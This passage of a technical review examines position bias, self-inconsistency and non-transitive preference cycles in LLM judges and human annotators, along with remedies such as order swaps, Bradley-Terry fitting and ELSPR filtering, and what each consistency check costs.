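| Claude-3-Haiku, MTBench | 0.89 | 78% | 57% | 0.18 |
| Claude-3-Haiku, DevBench | 0.90 | 80% | 23% | 0.75 |

GPT-4o and o1-mini picked the same winner equally often after a swap. GPT-4o almost never changed its answer when the order stayed the same, so nearly all its changes after a swap came from position. o1-mini changed its answer on about 20% of same-order repeats and 24% of swaps, so most of its changes after a swap could be noise. Shi and colleagues' conclusion that the position bias of capable judges isn't due to random variation fits GPT-4o much better than o1-mini.

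Claude-3-Haiku's results on DevBench are close to the worked example. A judge with no preferences and b = −2 would score 0.90 for stability, 21% agreement after a swap and 0.76 for preference fairness. The match doesn't prove that Claude-3-Haiku ignored the answers, because other combinations of preferences and bias could produce similar numbers and DevBench allowed ties. But anyone who looked only at its stability would have considered it fairly reliable.

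Reports of position consistency should also give the judge's error rate. Gemini-1.5-flash scored 92% for consistency on DevBench, the highest of all 15 judges, but failed to give a usable answer 96% of the time.

Shi and colleagues found that judges were more consistent when the answers differed more in quality, while answer length hardly mattered. The first result follows from the noise model, because a large d outweighs b. However, their measure of quality exaggerates the relationship. They used a model's win rate against a baseline, counted conflicting verdicts as ties, and defined the gap as the distance from 50%. If 60% of verdicts conflict, the win rate can't exceed 40% + 30% = 70%, so the gap can't exceed 20 points however good the model is. Part of the relationship therefore arises because inconsistent verdicts shrink the measured gap. Quality ratings from a separate source would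 avoid this.

### Judges that change their answers without a swap

In *Rating Roulette*, Haldar and Hockenmaier (2025) gave three open-weight judges identical prompts three times. They measured self-agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which corrects for chance as kappa does. An alpha of 1 means perfect agreement and 0 means agreement at chance level. Researchers often treat 0.8 as the threshold for good agreement.

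| Judge | Is the summary accurate? (SummaC) | Which conversation is better? (MT-Bench) |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.33 | 0.27 |
| DeepSeek-R1, distilled version | 0.63 | 0.51 |
| Qwen 3 32B | 0.79 | 0.56 |

Even Qwen 3, the most stable of the three, gave the same verdict in all three runs on only 61.3% of the MT-Bench comparisons. On average, a pair of its runs must have differed on at least 26% of the comparisons. A swap test would show at least that many changes even if position had no effect.

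Turning off sampling makes a judge more repeatable, because the model then always gives its most probable answer, but it doesn't make the answers more accurate. On SummaC, Qwen 3's balanced accuracy (the average of its accuracy on good and bad summaries) was 79.2% without sampling, 79.4% for a single sampled run and 80.6% for a majority vote of three runs.

Majority votes reduce noise, but they can make position bias worse unless the votes cover both orders. *The Coin Flip Judge?* estimates that 11 votes are enough to match the verdict of 50 votes 95% of the time. If a judge prefers B by 1 point, but A always comes first and the bias toward the first position is b = 2, a single vote goes to A 73% of the time and a majority of 11 votes goes to A 95% of the time.

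*The Coin Flip Judge?* randomised the order over its 50 trials, so its average rate of 13.6% minority verdicts reflects both noise and position effects. Its evidence of position bias is also ambiguous. With GPT-4o-mini as the judge, response A won the majority on 21 of 29 questions, which the paper attributes to A coming first. But if the order was random, A came second about half the time, and the judge may have preferred it regardless of position.

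### Results from 2026

In *Reliability without Validity*, Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026) ran both checks on 17 judges in March and April 2026, with three to five repeats per pair. They turned off sampling and suppressed the models' reasoning as far as the providers allowed. Unlike MT-Bench, JudgeBench has objectively correct answers, for example in mathematics and coding.

| Judge | Same-order alpha, MT-Bench | Verdict changed after a swap, MT-Bench | Verdict changed after a swap, JudgeBench |
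|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3 8B | 0.992 | 18.9% | 36.7% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 0.988 | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.932 | 11.4% | 10.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 0.889 | 13.7% | 19.6% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.958 | 3.8% | 2.2% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.977 | 3.5% | 2.0% |
| Average of all 17 | 0.944 | 9.9% | 17.3% |

The judge that repeated itself most reliably on MT-Bench, Qwen 3 8B, also changed its verdict most often after a swap. The noise model explains this combination, which Norman and colleagues call a consistency–bias paradox. Without sampling, a judge picks the first response whenever its preference d plus the position effect b is above zero. If b is 0.5 and d is 0.1, it picks the first response in either order, so it agrees with itself on 100% of same-order repeats and on no swaps. A swap changes the verdict on exactly those pairs where the preference is weaker than the position effect. This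 may be why most judges did worse on the harder benchmark, though Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro improved slightly there.

GPT-5.4-mini changed its verdict on 13.7% of MT-Bench pairs when the answers were swapped, yet its net position bias was only 0.013, one of the lowest scores. Norman and colleagues define this score as the distance between 0.5 and the share of comparisons that the first position wins. Noise alone probably can't explain the changes, because an alpha of 0.889 corresponds to a different verdict on only about 6% of same-order repeats, assuming the model's verdicts split evenly between two answers. More likely, the model favours the first position on some pairs and the second on others, and the two effects cancel out in the score.

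Some of the net scores are also hard to interpret. If a judge never gives a tie, and 18.9% of its verdicts change, always in favor of the first position, that position wins 18.9% + 81.1%/2 = 59.5% of comparisons. The score should then be at most 0.095, but Qwen 3 8B's was 0.192. Ties might explain the difference, since each tie lowers the first position's share of wins even when the judge has no position bias. The rate of changed verdicts, read alongside same-order repeats, is therefore a safer measure than the net score.

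### Labels and rubrics

An order swap usually moves the responses but leaves the labels "A" and "B" where they were, so a preference for a label can look like a preference for a position. Papadatos and Freedman (2024), in *Your LLM Judge may be biased*, found this in Llama 2 7B, an older and much weaker model. They asked it whether film reviews were "(A) negative" or "(B) positive", and it tended to choose B, even after they exchanged the meanings. This looked like a preference for the later option until they also listed B first, which showed that the model preferred the letter B. Replacing the letters with P and N raised its accuracy on negative reviews from 15% to 96% but lowered its accuracy on positive ones from 100% to 75%.

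Scoring each response separately prevents the order of the responses from affecting the scores, but other order effects can remain. *Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (2026) varied the order of the items within scoring rubrics. Even with GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge by the paper's main measure, switching from a fixed order to a balanced one changed the top-ranked response in 21% to 38% of cases.

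### Do people have position bias?

There is much less evidence on people comparing AI responses. Papadatos and Freedman cite research in which people favoured the option they had seen most recently when betting on sports, choosing food and comparing alternatives more generally. These findings may not apply to annotators who see two responses side by side and can reread them.

*Revisiting LLM Homogeneity Through a Multidimensional Lens* (Qiu, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a small annotation study of what makes two AI responses seem similar. Eight fluent English speakers from a university community rated the similarity of pairs of responses from 1 to 5, first overall and then, a day later, separately for meaning and form. In each round, every annotator saw three of their pairs again with the two responses swapped, after at least 12 other items.

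| Rating | Same score on the reversed repeat | Average change |
|---|---|---|
| Overall similarity | 16 of 24 | 0.33 points |
| Form | 18 of 24 | 0.25 points |
| Meaning | 19 of 24 | 0.21 points |

No score changed by more than one point. By comparison, two different annotators' overall ratings of the same pair differed by at most one point 78% of the time. So the annotators were considerably more consistent with themselves than with each other, though 24 judgments leave a wide margin of error (47% to 82% for the overall ratings).

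The study provides little evidence about position bias in preferences. Similarity is symmetric, so an annotator who favours the left-hand response has no obvious way to express that in a similarity rating. Qiu and colleagues also didn't repeat any items in the same order, so we can't tell whether the reversal caused any of the changes. Memory may also have made the ratings more consistent. The annotators rated about 83 items in roughly an hour, so 12 items could take about nine minutes.

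### Pairs of identical responses

Qiu and colleagues also gave each annotator two catch items per round, in which the same response appeared on both sides. Of the 48 ratings, 46 were the expected 5, and the other two were 4s from a single item. This is good evidence that the annotators were paying attention. But identical texts are easy to spot, so passing doesn't show that someone read the other pairs carefully.

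Showing annotators pairs of identical responses measures position bias directly. The responses are equally good, so if annotators have to pick one, how often they choose the first depends only on the position bias, b. About 12 such pairs are enough to detect b = 2 (an 88% preference for the first position) with 80% probability. Detecting b = 0.2 (55%) takes nearly 800 pairs, which is feasible for a language model or across a whole crowd, but not for one person.

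However, the result may not apply to pairs whose responses differ. An annotator who notices that the responses are identical might click the left one by default, but never choose a response for its position when they see a difference. If the form offers a tie option, the item becomes an attention check again, because "tie" is then the right answer.

### Remedies

The usual remedy is to randomise positions, which requires no extra judgements and stops a position effect from consistently favouring one model. Randomising also makes it possible to test for a position effect, because without one the first position should win about half of all comparisons. But it doesn't correct any individual label, and the test misses biases that favour the first position on some pairs and the second on others.

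A project can instead collect a judgment in each order and record a tie when the two conflict. Shi and colleagues say this is useful in practice but doesn't reduce the bias. Recording a tie discards the verdicts most affected by position, but the tie may reflect position bias, noise or a real lack of preference. The conflict also doesn't show which verdict to trust, though *Will the Judge Flip?* (2026) points out that one of them must be right on a question with a correct answer, because the two favour opposite responses.

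The remedies also affect the size of the differences that a reward model learns. Suppose A is better than B by 1 point and b = 2. The table shows the difference that a Bradley-Terry model would fit to many such judgments:

| Treatment | Fitted difference |
|---|---|
| A always first | 3 |
| B always first | −1 |
| Random order | 0.45 |
| Both orders, a conflict counts as half a vote each | 0.45 |
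| Both orders, conflicts dropped | 2 |
| Both orders, b estimated | 1 |

Randomising the order gets the sign right but makes the difference look less than half as large as it is. Counting conflicts as half votes gives the same answer on average, because it averages the two orders. Dropping conflicts cancels the position effect, but it discards 71% of these pairs and doubles the difference, as dropping contradictory repeats did in the earlier calculation.

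If the model is right, estimating b recovers the true difference. Zhang, Meng and colleagues (2026), in *BayesJudge*, prove that preference can be separated from position using verdicts from both orders, but not from only one. Suppose a judge chooses A 90% of the time when A comes first and 60% when A comes second. The log-odds are 2.20 and 0.41. Half their sum gives the true difference, d = 1.30, and half their difference gives the position effect, b = 0.90. A single verdict in each order isn't enough to estimate these probabilities, so the method has to pool many pairs. Zhang and colleagues also show that forced choices hide how often a judge sees a tie, so they recommend offering a tie option as well as swapping the order.

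In *DIAL*, Cai, Fan and colleagues (2026) estimate a separate b for each judge and have collected over 410,000 judgments from 21 judges in both orders. They show that we can sometimes estimate b even if no pair appears in both orders. If A is shown first against B, B first against C, and C first against A, the values of A, B and C cancel when we add the three log-odds, leaving 3b. The method fails if a developer only compares new models with old ones and always shows the new model's answer first, because we then can't tell b apart from an advantage of the new models.

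Cai and colleagues also warn against fitting an ordinary Bradley-Terry model to averages over both orders. Suppose A is 2 points better than B, B is 2 points better than C, and b = 2. Averaging the win probabilities over both orders gives log-odds of 1.05 for A over B and 1.05 for B over C, so the Bradley-Terry model implies 2.10 for A over C. Averaging the probabilities for A over C directly gives log-odds of 2.74.

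The main weakness of estimation is that it assumes b is the same for every pair. In the results from Shi and colleagues, Claude-3.5-Sonnet had almost no net bias on MTBench (0.01) but favoured the second position on DevBench (0.22). GPT-4o's scores on MTBench imply that the first position won in both orders on about 18% of pairs and the second on about 6%. Since GPT-4o hardly ever changed its answer when pairs were repeated in the same order, neither noise nor a single b that favours the first position can explain the 6%. For GPT-5.4-mini in the 2026 results, the estimated b might be close to zero and correct almost nothing, even though the order often decided the verdict.

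### Why both orders cost more with people

Running a language-model judge in both orders doubles the cost, but the cost is small. At the April 2026 list price that Norman and colleagues give for GPT-5.4-mini, reading a comparison of 2,000 tokens (roughly 1,500 words) costs about 0.15 cents, and the verdict adds few tokens. *Will the Judge Flip?* investigates whether developers could avoid the second call by using the model's internal activations during the first call to predict whether a swap would change the verdict.

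Qiu and colleagues paid their annotators $25 for two rounds, or about 30 cents per item. A second judgment from a person therefore costs roughly 200 times as much as one from the model, and it takes time the annotator could spend labelling a new pair.

The second judgment is also less informative when the judge is human. An annotator may recognise the responses and choose the same one again regardless of its new position, which would hide position bias. A language model has no record of the first call unless the developer includes it in the prompt.

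For human annotators, it makes sense to randomise the order of responses in every pair and repeat only a sample, half in the original order and half swapped. Both halves need the same delay before the repeat, so that memory and changes of mind affect them equally. The project also has to record which response appeared where, because position bias can't be detected from a file that lists only "chosen" and "rejected".

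## Cycles in language-model judges: removing, ranking through or modelling them

An order swap tests one pair at a time, so a judge can pass the test on every pair and still prefer A to B, B to C and C to A. In *Investigating Non-Transitivity in LLM-as-a-Judge*, Xu, Ruis and colleagues (2025) looked for such cycles in AlpacaEval. This benchmark has 805 instructions and ranks language models by how often a judge prefers their answers to those of one fixed baseline model.

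They used answers from 20 models and two older judges, GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-3.5-Turbo. For each pair of answers, they averaged the probability the judge gave each one over four calls, two in each order. If the average fell between 0.475 and 0.525, they recorded a tie.

When ties are possible, three comparisons can come out in 27 ways. Fourteen of these break transitivity, but only two are cycles. Six of the other twelve are patterns such as "A equals B, B equals C, but A beats C", which is a sensible set of answers if small differences add up. The other six have one tie and two wins, such as "A beats B, B beats C, but A equals C", which small differences can't explain. Xu and colleagues also report the rates without the tie rule, when only cycles count:

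| Quality of the three models | GPT-4-Turbo, with ties | GPT-4-Turbo, cycles only | GPT-3.5-Turbo, with ties | GPT-3.5-Turbo, cycles only |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All far apart | 4.0% | 0.2% | 21.4% | 1.1% |
| Best one far ahead, others close | 6.0% | 1.2% | 22.5% | 0.2% |
| Worst one far behind, others close | 4.0% | 1.0% | 22.9% | 1.9% |
| All close | 8.4% | 2.9% | 20.9% | 2.0% |

A judge that chose by coin flip would produce cycles in 25% of triples. GPT-4-Turbo's highest rate is 2.9%, about what the logistic noise model gives for three options spaced two logits apart. The rate also rises as the models being compared become more closely matched, as the noise model predicts.

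GPT-3.5-Turbo almost never cycled, even though swapping the order of the responses changed its winner in at least one of the three comparisons on over 96% of instructions. Xu and colleagues suggest that once averaging has cancelled the position bias, other fixed biases, such as a bias toward longer answers, decide the winner. A judge that follows a fixed bias is perfectly transitive, like the annotator who always chooses the longer response.

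GPT-3.5-Turbo's preference probabilities were less consistent with one another than GPT-4-Turbo's. If a judge prefers A to B with probability 0.9, and B to C with probability 0.9, the Bradley-Terry model implies that it prefers A to C with probability 0.99. Xu and colleagues measured how far the judges' probabilities were from the implied ones. GPT-4-Turbo scored 0.11 to 0.14 and GPT-3.5-Turbo scored 0.26 to 0.27, where 0 is a perfect fit.

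### Three more judges

In *LFQA-HP-1M*, Jahan, Iqbal and Ray Choudhury (2026) tested judges on long answers to questions, mostly from Reddit and Stack Exchange. They report violation rates of 4.7% for GPT-4o, 12.2% for Llama 4 and 15.3% for Gemini 2.5.

These rates may not be shares of all triads. Jahan and colleagues classify a triad as "not testable" if, for example, B beats both A and C, because the comparison of A with C can't then create a cycle. Such a triad is transitive, so leaving it out raises the violation rate. If they excluded every triad whose first two comparisons don't form a chain, the rate has the same form as the one in the crowdsourced media tests. A share c of circular triads then gives a rate of 3c/(1 + 2c), and the three rates correspond to about 1.6%, 4.4% and 5.7% of all triads.

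The cycle rate is also a weak guide to how well a judge predicts people's choices. GPT-4o had less than a third of Gemini's violations, but it matched human preferences only about one percentage point more often (69.4% against 68.3%). Jahan and colleagues also trained a simple logistic regression on nine quality scores, such as coherence and completeness. It can't produce cycles because it in effect gives each answer a total score and compares the totals, but it matched human preferences only as often as Gemini did (68.3%).

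Scoring each response once rules out cycles because the scores can always be put in order. Xu and colleagues suggest that turning scores into comparisons might introduce new violations of transitivity, but this can happen only if the judge scores a response again for each comparison.

Using a judge's probabilities instead of a single sampled verdict also removes most cycles caused by noise. In the earlier example with options one logit apart, single verdicts form a cycle 12.7% of the time, but the probabilities never do because the better option's probability is always above one half.

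### Is position bias the cause?

Xu and colleagues compared averaging over both orders with choosing one order at random. Averaging lowered GPT-4-Turbo's violations by 17% to 44%, with the smallest reduction when all three models were close. It slightly raised GPT-3.5-Turbo's violations, because it turned many of that model's position-driven verdicts into ties, and patterns with ties count as violations.

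Xu and colleagues then looked at the cycles that remained among the three closest models after averaging. On 217 instructions, GPT-4-Turbo picked the same winner in both orders for all three pairs. One of these had a cycle (0.5%), compared with 22 of the other 588 (3.7%). They conclude that position bias contributes to cycles but isn't the only cause, and that the judge's criteria may themselves produce cycles, as in rock-paper-scissors.

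One cycle in 217 is weak evidence for rock-paper-scissors preferences, and the difference between the two groups is weak evidence against position bias. In the logistic model from the previous section, the average over both orders always favours the better response, however strong the position effect, so position bias of that kind can't create a cycle after averaging. But swapping the order changes the winner mainly when two responses are nearly equal, which is also when a small quirk in one comparison can complete a cycle. Closeness in quality could therefore explain both the changed winners and the cycles.

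They also found that asking GPT-4-Turbo to reason before choosing made its choice depend less on the order of the answers, but roughly doubled the number of cycles, from 23 to 47. If position bias were the main cause of cycles, the number should have fallen.

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, describe how a judge could cycle for a reason. Suppose it prefers whichever response is better on at least two of three qualities:

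| Response | Rigour | Vividness | Richness |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | best | middle | worst |
| B | middle | worst | best |
| C | worst | best | middle |

If A beats B on rigour and vividness, B beats C on rigour and richness, and C beats A on vividness and richness, the same cycle would appear every time. Yu and colleagues offer this as a possible explanation but don't measure how often it occurs.

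### When the ranking depends on the baseline

AlpacaEval compares every model with one baseline. Xu and colleagues repeated the ranking with each of the 20 models as the baseline. Only 20% of models kept the same place in all 20 rankings, and on average two rankings put 61% of models in the same place. They attribute these differences to non-transitive judgments.

However, the overall win rates of the 20 models contained no cycles at all. Rankings can also depend on the baseline when a judge is perfectly transitive. Suppose it ranks four models' answers to two instructions as follows:

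- Instruction 1: A, X, B, Y
- Instruction 2: B, Y, A, X

With X as the baseline, A wins both times and B wins once, so A ranks higher. With Y as the baseline, B wins both times and A wins once, so B ranks higher. The models have different strengths on different instructions. Some of the movement in the 20 rankings may also be chance, because a win rate over 805 instructions has a margin of error of up to about three points and many of the models have similar win rates.

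A ranking that changes with the baseline is a good reason to use more than one baseline, but it doesn't show that the judge's preferences are cyclic.

### Removing the labels

Developers often train a small judge on the verdicts of a large one, and the small judge may learn the large one's cycles. Yu and colleagues designed ELSPR to prevent this by filtering the verdicts before training.

For each question, the method draws an arrow from the loser to the winner of every pair. If the winner changes when the two responses swap order, it draws arrows both ways to mark a tie. It then finds groups of responses where following the arrows can lead from any response to any other. Within each group, it ranks the responses by total wins and redraws the arrows to match. Finally, it drops every label that disagrees with the new arrows.

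The earlier annotator ranks five responses A, B, C, D, E but chooses E over A. All five responses are in one group because A beats B, B beats C, C beats D, D beats E and E beats A. A and B have three wins each, C has two, and D and E have one each, so the new order is A and B tied, then C, then D and E tied. ELSPR drops E over A, which contradicts this order. It also drops A over B and D over E, because a label that names a winner can't match a tie. Deleting only E over A would have removed all three cycles.

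Yu and colleagues also use the share of responses in such groups to measure non-transitivity. The large judge, Qwen2.5-Max, scored 68%, but this measure can be much higher than the cycle rates reported above. The five responses in the example score 100%, although only one answer in ten is odd and three of the ten triads are circular. Three responses score 100% without any cycle if A ties with B, B ties with C, and A beats C.

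ELSPR dropped about 20% of the labels. Yu and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on the labels from each of five sets of questions and compared the results:

| Training labels | Non-transitivity | Agreement with people |
|---|---|---|
| All | 64.3% | 66.5% |
| Filtered by ELSPR | 50.5% | 67.1% |

Removing a random 20% instead changed non-transitivity very little, so the reduction comes from which labels ELSPR removes. But we can't tell whether it comes from removing cycles, because ELSPR also removes at least one label from every pair whose winner changes after an order swap, and Yu and colleagues didn't test a filter that removes only those labels.

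The gain in agreement with people is only 0.6 points, or about four of the roughly 650 questions in the human data. Qwen2.5-Max agreed with people more often (68.9%) than the filtered judges did, even though it was much less transitive, which suggests that transitivity is not a reliable stand-in for quality.

### Ranking through a cycle

A developer can instead keep every label and fit a single ranking. Xu and colleagues compared every pair of the 20 models and fitted a Bradley-Terry model to the results.

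Suppose A beats B, B beats C, and C beats A, once each. The best-fitting Bradley-Terry scores make each response's expected number of wins equal its actual number. Each response won one of its two comparisons, so all three scores are equal, as they were for the votes of Ana, Ben and Cleo. Ranking through this cycle therefore produces a three-way tie.

If the cycle is lopsided, the scores differ. Suppose a judge chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% of the time, but A over C only 40% of the time. On average A wins 1.3 of its two comparisons, B wins 1 and C wins 0.7. The fitted scores are about 0.42, 0 and −0.42, so A ranks first and the model predicts that A beats C 70% of the time. The ranking is a reasonable summary of the total wins, but it gets the winner of one of the three pairs wrong, because the judge chooses C over A 60% of the time.

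Xu and colleagues checked their ranking against Chatbot Arena, where people vote on the answers. The table shows the Kendall correlation with Arena's ranking:

| | No correction for length | Correction for length |
|---|---|---|
| One baseline | 63.2% | 82.1% |
| Round-robin | 68.4% | 86.3% |

The round-robin helped by 4 to 5 points and correcting for length helped by 18 to 19, so length bias, which causes no cycles, had a much larger effect than the cycles did. The round-robin also used about ten times as many comparisons (190 pairs of models instead of 19), which would improve a ranking even if the judge's preferences contained no cycles. A version that chooses opponents of similar strength performed almost as well, and it compares the twentieth model with five opponents instead of 19.

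### A ranking part and a cyclic part

Total wins don't show how much of the data the ranking explains. HodgeRank, a method for pairwise data, splits preference strengths into a part that one score per response can explain and a part made up of cycles.

In the lopsided example, the log-odds are 2.20 for A over B, 2.20 for B over C, and 0.41 for C over A. If each response had a single score, they would add up to zero. They add up to 4.80, so the cyclic part is a third of that, 1.60, on each comparison. Subtracting it leaves 0.60 for A over B, 0.60 for B over C and −1.19 for C over A, which fits scores of 0.60, 0 and −0.60. The cyclic part makes up 78% of the total squared log-odds.

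Singh and Davidov showed that the strengths can have a cyclic part even when the choices are transitive. If A beat C 60% of the time in this example, the choices would have no cycle, but the cyclic part of the strengths would still be 1.33.

Random error makes the cyclic part differ from zero even if the judge has fixed values. With 20 judgments of each pair, the total of 4.80 has a standard error of about 1.1, so noise is an unlikely explanation. With one judgment of each pair, we couldn't calculate the total, because the log-odds of a single win are infinite. Noise becomes a bigger problem as the number of responses grows. For 20 responses, the ranking has 19 free numbers and the cyclic part has 171, so the cyclic part can easily fit noise.

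### A general preference model

Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Bradley-Terry Models*, build cycles into the reward model. They give each response a list of numbers instead of one score. With two numbers per response, the log-odds of A over B are

a₁b₂ − a₂b₁.

If the second number is 1 for every response, this becomes a₁ − b₁, the Bradley-Terry model. Other values allow cycles. The vectors A = (2.2, −0.09), B = (0, 1) and C = (−2.2, −0.09) give 2.2 for A over B, 2.2 for B over C and −0.4 for A over C, reproducing the lopsided example almost exactly. Swapping A and B only changes the sign, so the position of the responses can't affect the result. The network also needs to process each response only once, not once per pair.

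Zhang and colleagues prove that this model can represent any table of pairwise strengths if it uses enough numbers to describe each response. On a dataset of cyclic preferences, it was almost perfectly accurate, while a Bradley-Terry reward model did no better than guessing.

That shows the model can represent cycles, but not that annotators' preferences contain them. Zhang and colleagues created the cyclic dataset deliberately, which is easy to do even from entirely consistent ratings. A developer can compare A with B on honesty, B with C on helpfulness and C with A on truthfulness, then remove the criterion labels. The cycle comes from changing the criterion between pairs, and adding the criterion to the prompt would remove it.

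The model also beat Bradley-Terry reward models on RewardBench, a standard test. But RewardBench pairs one better response with one worse response for each prompt, so it contains no triads and can't measure how well a model handles cycles. The extra numbers must have helped in some other way.

### Several orderings in one model

Chawla, Thompson and Young (2026), in *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences*, suggest that a language model has several transitive orderings and uses a different one from call to call. Regenwetter and colleagues applied the same mixture model to Tversky's participants.

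They asked seven open-weight models to compare 50 jokes, 50 US cities by population, 50 isotopes by half-life, and 50 kinds of people in dilemmas about whom a runaway car should hit. They asked about every pair repeatedly, in both orders and with four versions of the prompt. In one cycle, GPT-OSS 20B chose to sacrifice a male athlete rather than a male executive, the executive rather than an old woman, and the old woman rather than the athlete.

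They first tested whether noise around a single ordering could explain the choices, and rejected this in nearly every case, even when they held the prompt and the order fixed. But their test uses strong stochastic transitivity, which requires that if A beats B and B beats C, each at least half the time, then A's win rate over C is at least the larger of those two rates. A model can violate this condition without having any cycle in its preferences.

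Suppose A and B are the same response except for a typo in B, and C is a completely different response. A judge with one fixed ordering might choose A over B 95% of the time, B over C 55% and A over C 57%. These rates fail the test because 57% is less than 95%, but the only cause is that some pairs are easier to compare than others. Chawla and colleagues acknowledge that they can't distinguish this kind of noise from the effect of multiple orderings.

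They then fitted a mixture of up to five Bradley-Terry models. The mixture reduced to a single ordering for eight combinations of language model and task, although the test had rejected a single ordering in all eight. One of these was Gemma 4 31B on the car dilemmas. Something other than multiple orderings must have caused the rejection there.

The mixture predicted held-out pairs at least as well as a single Bradley-Terry model in most cases, which is better evidence. The gains were largest for half-lives and the car dilemmas, and small or absent for jokes, even though the mixture had found more than one ordering of the jokes in five of the seven models.

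When a model has several orderings, they may reflect mistakes rather than different values. DeepSeek-R1 14B ranked Denver third by population in two of its orderings and 41st in its main one, but Denver is 19th. A developer would want to preserve different views about whom to protect, but not factual errors like these.

Chawla and colleagues also fitted their model to human votes on the car dilemmas. One ordering, with 59% of the weight, favoured children and pregnant women, while another, with 26%, favoured doctors and executives. The votes came from many people, so the orderings probably belong to different people, and the result isn't evidence that one person switches between them.

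A mixture of transitive orderings can't produce every cycle, because it has to satisfy the triangle inequality from the section on Tversky's gambles. The lopsided example breaks it (0.9 + 0.9 − 0.4 = 1.4, more than 1), so the models make different predictions:

| | A over B | B over C | A over C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Observed | 90% | 90% | 40% |
| Bradley-Terry | 60% | 60% | 70% |
| Best mixture of orderings | 78% | 78% | 57% |
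| General preference model | 90% | 90% | 40% |

The general preference model always fits best on the data used to fit it, so a fair comparison needs new judgments of the same pairs.

### Choosing a treatment for human labels

Removing the labels that form a cycle makes sense if they are mistakes. If they are, the cycle should disappear when the annotator judges the three pairs again, and the annotator should also contradict themselves on easy pairs. A reward model trained on the filtered labels should also beat one trained after random removal when the developer tests both on unfiltered labels. If the cycles occur only on close pairs, keeping the labels is better, since removing contradictory ones exaggerates small differences.

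A Bradley-Terry fit is enough if cycles are no more common than noise around fixed values would produce and run equally often in both directions. It's a sensible default because such cycles are useful evidence that the responses are close in value.

Multiple orderings are worth modelling if the pooled labels contain cycles but most annotators' own labels don't, as with Ana, Ben and Cleo. A mixture of orderings should also predict a person's new choices better than a single ranking for everybody. Both checks require knowing who gave each label.

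Using a general preference model requires the strongest evidence. The same people must repeat the same cycle in the same direction, on clearly more than two-thirds of their choices, while the criterion stays fixed. Most experiments with gambles have found few people who do this. If annotators apply a different criterion to each pair, clarifying the question would be an easier solution than modelling the confusion.

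## What each check costs and can detect in a crowd

Finding a person who repeats the same cycle takes dozens of judgments from that person, and few projects can afford it. Suppose a project with an ordinary budget has 500 annotators make 200 comparisons each. It shows 5% of the comparisons a second time, so each annotator gets ten repeats and the project pays for 5,000 extra judgments. At 30 cents per judgment, the repeats add $1,500 to a bill of $30,000.

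### Ten repeats per person

Ten repeats are too few to judge one annotator's consistency. If an annotator gives the same answer on eight of them, the 95% interval for their true rate of agreement runs from 49% to 94%, so they could be answering at random or be almost perfectly consistent.

Suppose the project flags anyone who agrees with themselves on fewer than seven of the ten repeated items. This rule flags 12% of annotators whose true self-agreement rate is 80%, and it passes 17% of those who click at random. If 50 of the 500 annotators click at random and the rest have a true rate of 80%, the rule flags 41 random clickers and 54 attentive annotators. Using the flag to decide pay or dismissals would be unfair to most of the people flagged.

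With 25 repeats per person and a cut-off of 17, both error rates fall to about 5%, but the project pays for 12,500 extra judgments. Repeating only easy pairs is cheaper. An attentive annotator might agree with themselves on 96% of easy pairs, as Dana did in the earlier example. If the project repeats ten easy pairs and flags anyone who agrees with themselves on fewer than eight, it flags fewer than 1% of such annotators and passes about 5% of random clickers.

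However, agreement on easy pairs doesn't show how noisy the labels are on typical ones. For that, the project needs to repeat a random sample and pool the results across annotators. The 5,000 repeats together estimate an average of 80% to within about 1.1 points, if every repeat is independent. Repeats from the same person aren't, because some people are more consistent than others. With m repeats per person, the variance of the estimate grows by a factor of

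1 + (m − 1)ρ,

where ρ is the share of the variation that lies between annotators. If annotators' true rates have a standard deviation of 10 points, ρ is about 0.06 and the margin grows from 1.1 to 1.4 points.

This is precise enough to compare two versions of the instructions. If half of the annotators get each version, the project has an 80% chance of detecting a difference in self-agreement of about 4 points. Estimating only the overall average takes even fewer repeats, since two per person give a margin of about 2.5 points.

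### Position

Testing for position bias needs no extra judgments if the software randomises which response comes first and records the order. Over 200 comparisons, an annotator with no position bias has a 95% chance of choosing the first response between 43% and 57% of the time, so an annotator who always chooses the first response is easy to detect.

This count misses biases that differ from pair to pair. To find them, the project can swap the order of the responses on half of its 5,000 repeats and compare how often annotators agree with themselves on swapped and unswapped repeats. This comparison is much less sensitive than the count. Swapping would typically have to change the chance of choosing a response by about 18 percentage points for the project to have an 80% chance of detecting the bias.

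### Triads and rankings

A transitivity test needs three responses to the same prompt, and one person must judge all three pairs separately. If a project has 500 annotators and only one pair per prompt, giving each annotator ten triads requires 10,000 extra judgments, twice as many as giving each ten repeats. It also requires up to 5,000 new responses, or as few as ten if everyone judges the same ten prompts.

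For the purpose of catching random clickers, the project would do better to spend those judgments on repeats. Suppose attentive annotators agree with themselves on 80% of repeats on average, and the three responses are evenly spaced in value. The logistic model then gives them cycles in about 5% of triads, compared with 25% for random clickers. These are the best simple rules for 20 extra judgments per person:

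| Check | Rule for flagging | Attentive annotators flagged | Random clickers passed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 repeats | Agreement on fewer than 14 | 9% | 6% |
| 10 triads | Two or more cycles | 8% | 24% |

A ranking can't test whether an annotator's preferences are transitive, because it forces the responses into a single order. A ranking of nine responses, the most that InstructGPT's labelers ranked at once, contains 84 triads, but none of them can be circular. Suppose an annotator would choose A over B, B over C, and C over A if they saw each pair separately. When they rank all three together, they have to put one response first. If they settle on A, B, C, the file records A over C, the opposite of what they would have chosen from that pair alone.

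A project could check whether this happens by showing some of the ranked responses again as separate pairs. Looking for cycles among all nine responses would take 36 comparisons. Showing only A and C would take one comparison, but a conflict with the ranking could then be ordinary noise, so the project would also have to repeat some rankings.

### The checks side by side

The table assumes ten tests per annotator. All of the checks also require a record of who gave each answer and when.

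| Check | Extra judgments | What the task must supply | What a failure can mean | What is lost without a facilitator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat in the same order | 5,000 | A gap long enough to forget the first answer | Near-indifference, carelessness or a change of mind | Asking which of these it was |
| Order swap | 5,000 | Recorded positions, plus some repeats in the same order | Position bias or noise | Asking whether the person read both responses |
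| Reworded question | 5,000 | Two wordings with the same meaning, plus some repeats of one wording | Sensitivity to wording, noise, or wordings that differ after all | Asking how the person understood each wording |
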